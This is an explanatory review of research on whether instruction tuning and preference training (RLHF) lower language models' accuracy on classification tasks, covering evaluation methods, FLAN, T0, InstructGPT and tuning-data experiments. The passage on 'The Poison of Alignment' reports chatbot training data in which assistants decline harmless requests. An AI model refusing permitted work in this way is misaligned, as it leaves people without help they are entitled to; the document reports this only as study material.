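# Does instruction tuning and human-preference training lower accuracy on classification tasks?

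## How language models classify text, and what tuning changes

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict each token from the ones before it, which produces a base model. They usually then train the base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This further training is called tuning, and it produces a tuned model, which developers often call an "instruct" or "chat" model.

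Base and tuned models can both do classification tasks, in which the answer must be one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Some studies have found that tuned models assign labels less accurately than the base model they came from, or than an earlier, sometimes much larger model. Others have found no loss, or a gain. The results depend partly on which models the researchers compared and how they got a label from each one.

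### Getting a label out of a model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's models on 872 snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. One prompt contains a request to classify a snippet's sentiment as positive or negative, followed by the text "this film seems thirsty for reflection, itself taking on adolescent qualities" and, at the end, "Label:". Suppose the correct label is negative. Researchers commonly get the model's answer in one of three ways.

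In label scoring, the researcher looks up the probability that the model gives to each label as the next piece of text and takes the label with the higher one, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If the model gives 0.12 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative" and the rest to other words, the answer is "positive", which is the wrong label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, handled two-way classification this way, after giving the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

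When a label has several tokens, the researcher adds up their log-probabilities:

score(label) = Σ log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the label)

Every extra token lowers this sum, which puts long labels at a disadvantage, so many studies divide the sum by the label's length. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler problem, which is that different wordings of the same idea compete for a limited amount of probability. "Bad" could reasonably continue the prompt above, and any probability it receives is unavailable to "negative". The paper's remedy is to divide each label's probability by the probability it would have in that kind of task without the specific input. If the model gives "positive" 0.10 and "negative" 0.04 after a bare "Label:" with no snippet, then the snippet has multiplied the probability of "positive" by 1.2 and that of "negative"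 by 2.5. The corrected answer is therefore "negative", even though the model itself has not changed.

Another method is to pose the task as a multiple-choice question. The prompt lists "A. positive" and "B. negative" and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of the letters A and B. Letters have no synonyms and do not differ in length. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that a list also lets the model compare the options. But the model has to connect each letter with its option, which small models may not have learned to do. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested 26 base models with two billion parameters each (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size). Of the three formats they tried, the letter format was the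 least useful for tracking the models' progress during training. In one case, two evaluation setups that differed in format and several other details ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. The order of the options may matter too, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) used each list both as released and reversed.

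Researchers have not settled on names for these methods. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024), for instance, uses "label scoring" for the letter method and "string scoring" for comparing the probabilities of the answers' own words.

The remaining method is to let the model write a reply and have a program extract the label from it. This is closest to how people use tuned models. A reply of "Negative" is easy to process, but if the reply is "The reviewer seems ambivalent, though on balance critical", a search for the two labels finds neither, and the researcher must decide whether to count the item as wrong, drop it or read it by hand. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) describes this problem of answers outside the permitted list and avoids it by using the probabilities of the permitted labels instead.

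Some evaluations use different methods for base and tuned models. *Global PIQA* (2025), which tests commonsense reasoning rather than classification, provides probability scoring for base models and written replies of up to 2,048 tokens for tuned ones. This is practical because a base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, but any difference between the two models' scores then reflects the method as well as the model.

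Prompts also vary in whether they include solved examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the item. A few-shot prompt adds a few solved examples, from which the model picks up the task without any change to its parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. It described zero-shot prompting as in some cases "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form of answer to give without seeing an example. Ouyang and colleagues report that the six-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 scored 61.6% on SST zero-shot, where guessing would score about 50%, and 93.0% with fifteen examples. Fifteen examples are probably too few to teach a model what a bad review sounds like, so they more likely showed it what task to do.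 Zero-shot tests therefore tend to favour tuned models, whose training has prepared them for instructions without examples.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of items that get the correct label. It can mislead when one label is rare. If 10 of 100 messages are abusive, a program that always answers "not abusive" has an accuracy of 90% but catches no abuse. A second program catches 9 of the abusive messages, misses one, and wrongly flags 11 harmless ones. Those 12 mistakes give it an accuracy of 88%, lower than the first program's, even though it is more useful for finding abuse.

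F1 corrects for this by combining two other numbers. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, here 9 out of 20, or 0.45. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the program flagged, here 9 out of 10, or 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.45 × 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.60

The program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0. When there are several labels, researchers often use macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

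Papers on question answering also report an "f1", but there it measures how much the words of a written answer overlap with those of a reference answer. The f1 figures that Ouyang and colleagues give for the reading tests SQuAD and DROP are of this type, not classification results.

### What each stage of training rewards

Language models are first trained to predict text. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the web, and each training step raised the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Models learn to classify text as a by-product. Where a web page has a review followed by a star rating, a model that can tell praise from complaint will predict the rating better. But training rewards the model for predicting whatever the author wrote, even if an angry reviewer clicked five stars by mistake.

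The next stage, instruction tuning, usually keeps the same objective but trains the model to predict good responses to instructions. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write such responses for a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. This stage rewards resemblance to the written response, so it rewards correct labels only if the set includes classification prompts with correct labels, and not just emails and stories, for example. Some instruction-tuning collections, such as FLAN and T0, consist of existing language tasks, including classification, rewritten as instructions.

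The third stage trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, the reward model r gives each a score, and training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

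The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer y₁. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If y₁ scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The reward model learns from the contractors' preferences. Their instructions asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with details such as clear language and no rambling, and told them to put helpfulness first while producing the training data. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two replies to the film snippet both give the label "negative" but one adds a clear sentence of explanation, a contractor may well prefer the one with the explanation. That comparison carries information about style but not about labels. If the replies had different labels, an attentive contractor would presumably prefer the correct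 one, so the comparisons also reflect correctness, mixed with everything else the contractors liked. However, classification made up only 3.5% of the prompts in the comparison data, against 45.6% for open-ended generation.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the instruction-tuned model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. To prevent the model from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that the model maximised

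r(x, y) − β log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

Here P_old is the probability of the reply under the instruction-tuned model, P_new is its probability under the model in training, and β was 0.02. If training makes a reply ten times as likely, its reward falls by 0.02 × log 10, or about 0.05 points. The whole procedure, from human comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the best-known form of preference training.

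None of these stages requires checking labels against correct answers. Tuning could still improve classification, because a model that responds to the instruction instead of continuing its text will more often produce a usable label. It could also lower accuracy if the changes that make replies more likeable disrupt whatever the model used to distinguish between labels. The training objectives alone are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

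### The term "alignment tax"

Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax, "alignment" being the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. According to Wiktionary, the term comes from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's page on the term includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lower performance.

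*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, applied the term to language models' test scores. Its main intervention was a prompt containing 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Askell and colleagues ran the same tests with and without the prompt. In Python programming, small models did significantly worse with it, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. In predicting the last word of a passage, models did slightly worse with the prompt, and the loss hardly depended on their size. Neither test is a classification task, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might lower scores more than a prompt does. Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for losses after RLHF, mainly in question answering and translation.

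*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, defines the narrow sense of "alignment tax". There is a performance tax on a capability if the more aligned model performs worse on it than the unaligned pretrained model. The tax is negative when tuning improves the score. It is also specific to the capability, so a tax on translation is no evidence of a tax on classification.

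### Three comparisons

Leike's definition compares a tuned model with its own base. Researchers call the two models a matched pair when they test both on the same items. Both models have the same size and original training data, so any gap in accuracy must come from the tuning or from the test. The test can easily contribute, because tuned models often get their prompts in a chat format and base models in plain text. For example, Askell and colleagues presented problems as a conversation between a human and an assistant whenever they used their long prompt. A matched pair also shows only the combined effect of all the tuning, so researchers have to keep and test the model at each stage to separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training.

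Other studies compare a tuned model with its predecessor, such as the previous version of a commercial chatbot. The predecessor may also be tuned, so the study may be comparing two ways of tuning rather than a tuned model with an untuned one. The models may also differ in size and original training data, and the company may not have disclosed either. A drop in accuracy is useful to anyone deciding whether to switch to the new version, but it is weak evidence about preference training.

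Comparing a tuned model with a larger earlier model also introduces a known difference in size, which alone can account for a large gap. On SST, Ouyang and colleagues' smallest tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 81.2% zero-shot. That was 22 points above its own base model (59.2%) but almost 9 points below the 175-billion-parameter base model (89.8%). With fifteen solved examples in the prompt, the tuned model scored 83.8% and its own base 84.2%, a difference of three or four snippets out of 872. The large base model scored 94.4%.

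## Controlled experiments on instruction tuning

Unlike outsiders studying a commercial model, researchers who tune a model themselves know exactly what the tuning added and can repeat it with one part changed. Two such experiments from 2021, FLAN and T0, are the strongest evidence against a general loss of accuracy. In both, tuning greatly improved accuracy on types of classification task that the tuning data did not include.

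### Tuning on many labelled tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN. They sorted 62 existing datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks and wrote ten templates per dataset that turn an item into an instruction and a response.

A model improves at tasks it has practised, so Wei and colleagues left whole clusters of tasks out of the tuning and tested the model on those. To test sentiment analysis, for example, they used a version of FLAN tuned on everything except sentiment. Three of the clusters they tested consist of classification tasks: sentiment, paraphrase detection (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither).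 For instance, "The museum closes on Mondays" contradicts "Visitors can enter on any day".

The table shows accuracy in per cent on eight of these datasets. FLAN's scores are averages over up to ten wordings of the instruction.

| Dataset | Base, zero-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Base, few-shot | FLAN, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 76.9 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 94.8 |
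| Sent140 (sentiment) | 41.4 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 84.7 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 97.9 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 53.7 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 39.0 | 44.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 (inference) | 39.9 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| WNLI (inference) | 56.3 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 55.4 |

Without solved examples, FLAN beat its base model on all eight datasets. Its largest gain was almost 42 points on SST-2, probably mostly because zero-shot tests favor tuned models, since five examples raised the base model's accuracy to 92.3%. When both models had examples in their prompts, FLAN led by only two points on SST-2 and by three to twelve points on six other datasets, but scored nine points below its base on WNLI. The WNLI result is weak evidence that tuning lowers accuracy, because FLAN's score there depended heavily on the wording of the instruction and reached 70.4%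 with the best wording.

The two models got different prompts. Wei and colleagues gave the base model OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts, because an untuned model handles plain instructions badly, and did not adjust them for LaMDA-PT. FLAN's prompts ended with a list of the permitted labels. In the few-shot tests in the table, the base model saw one to five examples and FLAN saw two to sixteen. Some of FLAN's lead could therefore come from better prompts.

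Wei and colleagues addressed this problem in another experiment using prompt tuning, which freezes a model's parameters and places a short series of adjustable numbers in front of each input. These numbers are optimised on labelled data, so each model gets a prompt made for it. With the full training sets, FLAN still scored higher than the base model, with 91.7% against 82.0% on RTE and 98.2% against 87.5% on CB, both inference tasks, and 74.0% against 54.9% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. None of FLAN's instruction-tuning data came from the same task cluster as the test. This is better evidence of a real gain than the zero-shot scores, because on the larger datasets the base model had thousands of labelled examples from which to learn the task.

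FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference, none of which is a classification task. Most of these tests ask for the best way to finish a sentence or passage, which a base model already does, so instructions add little. FLAN lost by a point or less on three of the tests (HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273).

Model size mattered more. Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On held-out tasks, tuning clearly helped the two largest models and hurt the three smallest. They suggest, but did not test, that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. The average also combines natural language inference with commonsense completion and factual questions, so the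 result is not purely about classification.

### T0 and the question of size

T0 makes the size effect harder to interpret. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues made T0 by tuning an 11-billion-parameter model on a similar collection of datasets, with prompts from 36 contributors whom they encouraged to vary the style. They left all natural language inference and three other types of task out of the tuning data. They tested the model before and after tuning with the same prompts and label scoring, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one in FLAN's main table.

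Tuning raised the median accuracy over all prompts on each of four classification datasets: from 51.8% to 81.2% on RTE, from 33.9% to 78.6% on CB, from 32.9% to 44.7% on the first round of ANLI, and from 50.2% to 57.2% on WiC. The model gained up to 45 points even though it was roughly the size at which FLAN's tuning hurt performance.

Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. Their base model, a version of Google's T5, had a different architecture and had first learned to fill in missing words, and their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. A third possibility is that the untuned model had almost no accuracy to lose, because its scores on RTE and WiC, which have two labels, and on CB and ANLI, which have three, were all what guessing would produce. T0 is good evidence that tuning can create zero-shot ability. But its main tests gave no examples in the prompt,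 so they could not have revealed damage to an ability that the base model showed only with examples.

The gains were uneven for a smaller version of T0 with three billion parameters. It scored 64.1% on RTE and 50.0% on CB, both higher than the untuned 11-billion-parameter model's scores, but its accuracy on ANLI and WiC was still around chance.

Like T5, the base version of GPT-3 also guessed. Sanh and colleagues gave it ten different prompts for RTE. The prompt from OpenAI's own paper produced 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine had a median of 53.0%. A base model's zero-shot score therefore depends partly on how well the prompt is written, which is a reason to be cautious about any large zero-shot gain.

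### What the tuning data contains

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets with correct answers, many of them classification datasets. Much of the data used to train chatbots is different, and the choice of data can change the result considerably.

Both projects show signs of this. Wei and colleagues added clusters of tasks one at a time and found that the average on held-out tasks kept rising, except that the sentiment cluster contributed almost nothing. They also tuned a model on the same inputs and answers without any instructions. It scored 50.5% on natural language inference, compared with FLAN's 56.2%, and did far worse on the other types of task. For T0, Sanh and colleagues added ten datasets, nearly all of them for question answering. Their full table shows the median on RTE falling from 81.2% to 65.0%, then recovering to 84.8% after they added six more datasets. But they write that the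 medians rose with each addition, so it is unclear how much weight to give the drop.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared three kinds of tuning data. They took 20,000 examples each from P3 (the collection of prompts used to train T0), Alpaca (general requests, such as to describe or create something) and CodeAlpaca (programming requests). They tuned Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on each set and on every combination of the sets.

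The language score below is an average over six tests, none of them a classification task. ARC, RACE and MMLU are exam-style multiple-choice tests, which differ from classification because each question has its own answer options rather than a fixed set of labels. In the other three tests, the model has to identify the best completion or solution. The code score is the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt. For the chat score, GPT-4 graded replies to 1,180 requests on a scale from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues did not give the untuned models a chat score, because those models could not follow the instructions.

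| Tuning data | Language, 7B | Language, 13B | MMLU only, 13B | Code, 13B | Chat, 7B | Chat, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 15.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| CodeAlpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 51.5 | 17.9 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 50.3 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

P3 produced the best language scores of the three sets and by far the worst chat scores. The eight parts of the chat grade help to explain the gap. At 7 billion parameters, the models tuned on P3 and on Alpaca were almost level on logical correctness (47.2 and 47.6), but the P3 model scored far lower on completeness (29.0 and 48.0) and readability (64.4 and 88.0). P3's answers are mostly short, so a model tuned on them may give a correct answer that a chatbot user finds too brief. This brevity hardly matters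 for classification, where one word is enough.

All seven mixtures raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average score but lowered its MMLU score, with the largest drop, 4.3 points, coming from Alpaca. The smaller model's MMLU score rose with six of the seven. In FLAN, the smaller models did worse instead, so there is probably no simple rule about size. Larger models may have more room to fall on a knowledge test because they start with higher scores.

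Programming accuracy fell to 0.3% after tuning on P3 alone, but a mixture of P3 and CodeAlpaca scored 18.2%, higher than the untuned model. The model tuned on P3 alone may have learned to give short answers, which are useless for writing programs, rather than severely lost programming ability.

### Growing amounts of data, and refusals

Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Disperse-Then-Merge* that more tuning data is not always better. They tuned Llama 2 on increasing portions of TÜLU-V2-mix, a collection of 326,154 examples from eleven sources, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems. Neither score is a classification result. A few BBH problems have fixed labels such as "yes" and "no", but the reported score is an average over all BBH problems.

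Scores on MMLU and BBH rose at first and then declined as the amount of tuning data grew. Fu and colleagues call the decline an alignment tax, but it doesn't meet the definition in Jan Leike's essay, because the 7-billion-parameter model tuned on all the data still beat its base, with 49.7% against 46.0% on MMLU and 42.8% against 39.4% on BBH. It also beat the base on their seven other tests. The model lost accuracy only relative to one tuned on less data. When a study compares two tuned models, the newer one may therefore score lower than the older one and still beat the base model.

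The decline persisted when Fu and colleagues kept only examples that an automatic grader rated highly, and also when they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text to prevent forgetting. They then split the tuning data into ten parts, trained on nine of them in turn, and kept the tenth for checking. Early in training, the model's prediction error fell about equally on the training data and on unseen data. Towards the end, it fell nearly 20 times as much on the training data. They infer that the model was by then mostly learning quirks of the dataset, such as rare words and symbols. To reduce this effect, they tuned four models on different quarters of the data and averaged their parameters, so that quirks peculiar to one quarter would tend to cancel out. The averaged model scored 50.4% on MMLU and 44.5% on BBH, a fairly small improvement over ordinary tuning.

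Refusals in the tuning data may be a more specific cause of lower accuracy. Data taken from chatbots contains many replies in which the assistant declines to help, sometimes with harmless requests. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) combined conversations from a chat app with a public dataset, then made a second version of the data without refusals. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each version with the same settings.

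| Test | Base model | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.6 | 22.6 | 28.1 |

Bekbayev and colleagues summarise this as a relative loss of 4 to 33% from refusals. The 33% is the difference between scores of 12.2 and 9.2 on HumanEval, or five of its 164 problems. The differences on MMLU and DROP are more substantial.

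It is less clear that the refusals caused the losses. Removing those replies cut the dataset by about a third and also removed any topics and styles they shared. Tuning on another version, with a random third of the examples removed, would have shown whether using less data helps by itself, as the results of Fu and colleagues suggest it can. Refusals also cannot explain all of the losses, because the model tuned without them still did worse than its base model at programming and on DROP. None of the four tests is a classification task.

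### The learning rate

Losses can also depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the damage from tuning is due to a high learning rate.

One experiment tuned models with three to four billion parameters on two specialised tasks and measured the effect on general abilities. In ESCI, a classification task, the model labels a product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant to a shopping query. The other task, MedCalc, requires clinical calculations from a patient note. The general score covered instruction following, school mathematics and programming. The experiment therefore measures what specialised training does to other abilities,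 and cannot show what general tuning does to classification. At least one of the models had already been instruction-tuned, so the starting point was not always a base model.

On MedCalc, with a learning rate of 0.000001, the three models averaged 53.4% on the task and 69.2% on the general tests. With a rate five times as high, they averaged 55.8% and 38.1%. The higher rate raised the average on the new task by 2.4 points but lowered it on the general tests by 31 points. Anyone who saw only the results at the higher rate would conclude that this kind of tuning is very destructive.

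Lin and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage. Under certain assumptions,

general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where the general loss is how much worse the model becomes at predicting general text, Δ is the improvement wanted on the new task, λ is the size of each training step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate makes λ smaller and so reduces the second term. The first term does not contain λ, so the limit never reaches zero however small the steps are. This fits their experiments, in which a low rate greatly reduced the loss but did not always eliminate it. However, the formula only gives a ceiling, and the true loss could be far below it.

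The largest safe step also depends on the form of the training answers. It is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of tokens per example that the model finds very unlikely. If an answer with written reasoning contains sixteen such tokens and a bare label contains one, the bare label allows steps four times as large. On ESCI, training at the higher learning rate caused little loss of general ability when the answers were labels alone, but not when they also included reasoning. Tuning a model to classify may therefore harm its general ability less than many other forms of tuning, provided that the training answers are short.

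A later paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), supports the main point with other models and tasks. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. They compared the settings that scored best on the new task with gentler ones, which used a lower learning rate and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step). The gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a broad set of earlier abilities, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities, which favors the gentler settings by about eight points.

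These findings weaken some of the evidence that particular kinds of data cause losses. Wang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00005 and Bekbayev and colleagues used 0.0001, ten and twenty times the higher rate in the MedCalc experiment. Learning rates are hard to compare across models and batch sizes, so this does not prove that either was too high. But neither group reports a run at a lower rate, and some of the losses they attribute to the data might shrink or disappear in such a run.

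### From small experiments to commercial models

Like any matched pair, these experiments hold model size and original training data constant, and the better ones also separate the effects of particular tuning data and settings. They show that a model can be taught to follow instructions without losing accuracy, but they provide much less evidence about how often commercial tuning lowers it.

One reason is scale. Apart from FLAN, none of these experiments tuned a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the direction of the effect changed with size both in FLAN and in the MMLU scores of Wang and colleagues. For lack of computing power, Bekbayev and colleagues could not fully tune anything larger than 7 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues lost access to their computers before they could try more datasets or larger models. A company can afford to test many learning rates and data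 mixtures and keep the best result, which might avoid losses in accuracy that a single academic run would suffer. But it may choose by chat quality, and the P3 and Alpaca results show that this can favour a different model from the one with the best test scores.

The experiments also differ in their tuning data. The clear gains in classification come from FLAN and T0, which were tuned on existing language tasks with known answers. The later experiments used data closer to a chatbot's but did not measure general classification before and after tuning. They therefore don't show how chat-style tuning affects general classification, which is what matters most for commercial models.

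All of these experiments used supervised examples, while commercial chatbots usually also go through preference training. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data as baselines for InstructGPT, which allows a comparison of tuning with and without preference training on the same base model.

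## Controlled experiments on preference training and other reinforcement learning

OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with models tuned on FLAN and T0 measured people's preferences rather than accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The prompts were requests from OpenAI's customers, and only about 18% were classification or question answering, which put models trained mostly to give short, correct answers at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues published no accuracy scores for these two models, so the experiment leaves open whether preference training lowers accuracy compared with tuning on labelled datasets.

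The paper's best-known finding is that contractors preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model. But the small tuned model was less accurate on RTE, scoring 54.5% to the large base model's 61.4% with fifteen solved examples in the prompt.

### InstructGPT on sentiment and inference

The appendix of the InstructGPT paper provides more direct evidence by reporting accuracy on two classification datasets, SST and RTE. The RTE test has 277 passages, each with a yes-or-no question about what the passage implies. Ouyang and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-3 at each of three sizes. The first two are the base model and an instruction-tuned model. The third, "PPO", went through preference training and is named after the reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The fourth, "PPO-ptx", which they call InstructGPT,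 also trained on ordinary text during preference training. They gave all versions the same prompts and used label scoring, averaged over the tokens of each label.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with fifteen solved examples in the prompt.

| Dataset and model size | Base | Instruction-tuned | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1.3B | 84.2 | 90.9 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| SST, 6B | 93.0 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
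| SST, 175B | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE, 1.3B | 58.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| RTE, 6B | 68.2 | 65.7 | 58.5 | 69.7 |
| RTE, 175B | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

On SST, the PPO models scored about five points below their base models at the two smaller sizes. They got 42 fewer of the 872 snippets right at 1.3 billion parameters and 44 fewer at 6 billion. At 175 billion there was no difference. With 872 snippets, the random choice of test items would rarely move a score near 90% by more than about two points. The losses are therefore probably real, although there is only one model of each kind. They are direct evidence that preference training can lower accuracy on a classification task.

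RTE is less informative. The PPO model scored ten points below its base at 6 billion parameters but ten points above it at 175 billion, a gap of 27 questions in each case. The 175-billion-parameter base model also did worse than the 6-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the prompt did not suit it. Some of the apparent gain at 175 billion may be due to the base model's unusually low score.

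Without solved examples, the PPO models instead beat their base models on SST by 22, 20 and 2 points, from the smallest model to the largest. As in other zero-shot tests, much of this gain probably comes from the models recognising the task.

Comparing the instruction-tuned and PPO columns does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the PPO models did not start from the instruction-tuned models in the table. The instruction-tuned models made 16 passes through the contractors' example responses, whereas the starting models for PPO made only two and also trained on some ordinary text. At 1.3 billion parameters, SST accuracy is 90.9% for the instruction-tuned model and 79.4% for the PPO model. Some of this 11.5-point gap could come from the difference in supervised training, but we can't tell how much because the table has no scores for the starting models.

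### Mixing ordinary text into preference training

The losses that led Ouyang and colleagues to develop PPO-ptx were mostly outside classification. The next table shows the 175-billion-parameter model's scores with solved examples in the prompt. The scores are word-overlap F1 for SQuADv2 and DROP, accuracy for HellaSwag, and BLEU (overlap with a human translation) for translation.

| Test | Base | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the loss recovered |
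|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | all |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | all |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |

Without solved examples, PPO-ptx recovered 78% of the loss on SQuADv2, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP.

Some of the loss in reading comprehension may come from a change in style. Suppose the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44". The reply is right, but only three of its twelve words match, so its overlap score is 0.40 instead of 1. Label scoring does not penalise wordy replies this way. This may be one reason the losses on SST were smaller, but Ouyang and colleagues did not test it.

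PPO-ptx adds a third term to the quantity that the model maximises during reinforcement learning:

average over prompts of [ r(x, y) − β log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) ) ] + γ × average over ordinary texts z of [ log P_new(z) ]

The first two terms, the reward and the penalty for drifting, are the same as in plain PPO. The third rewards the model for giving a high probability to passages from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. For PPO-ptx, Ouyang and colleagues used γ = 27.8 and eight of these passages for every reply, which doubled the training time.

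The second term discourages change only in replies to customers' prompts, so it may not be enough to protect old abilities. A model could stay close to its starting point on requests for stories and emails while its predictions for other kinds of text drift. The third term acts on those predictions directly.

Two experiments with the 1.3-billion-parameter model support this explanation. When Ouyang and colleagues removed the third term and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the declines in score on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward fell considerably. When they kept the third term and set γ to 20 or more, the scores on both tests recovered and the reward fell less. Contractors liked PPO and PPO-ptx about equally.

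On SST, PPO-ptx came within 0.7 points of the base model at all three sizes. This is a fairly independent check, because Ouyang and colleagues used SQuADv2 and DROP, not SST, to study how to set γ. On RTE, PPO-ptx was four points below its base model at the smallest size and above it at the other two. The finished InstructGPT models were therefore not consistently less accurate at classification than their base models. However, the same training without ordinary text lowered accuracy on SST at two of the three sizes.

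### Larger models lost less

Anthropic ran a similar experiment without mixing ordinary text into the reinforcement learning, and the effect again depended on model size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model learned to score lower.

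The models had no supervised training on human-written responses. Before reinforcement learning, they only learned to reproduce the predictions they would make if given the long prompt of Askell and colleagues. Comparing them with the base models therefore comes closer than OpenAI's comparison to measuring the effect of preference training alone.

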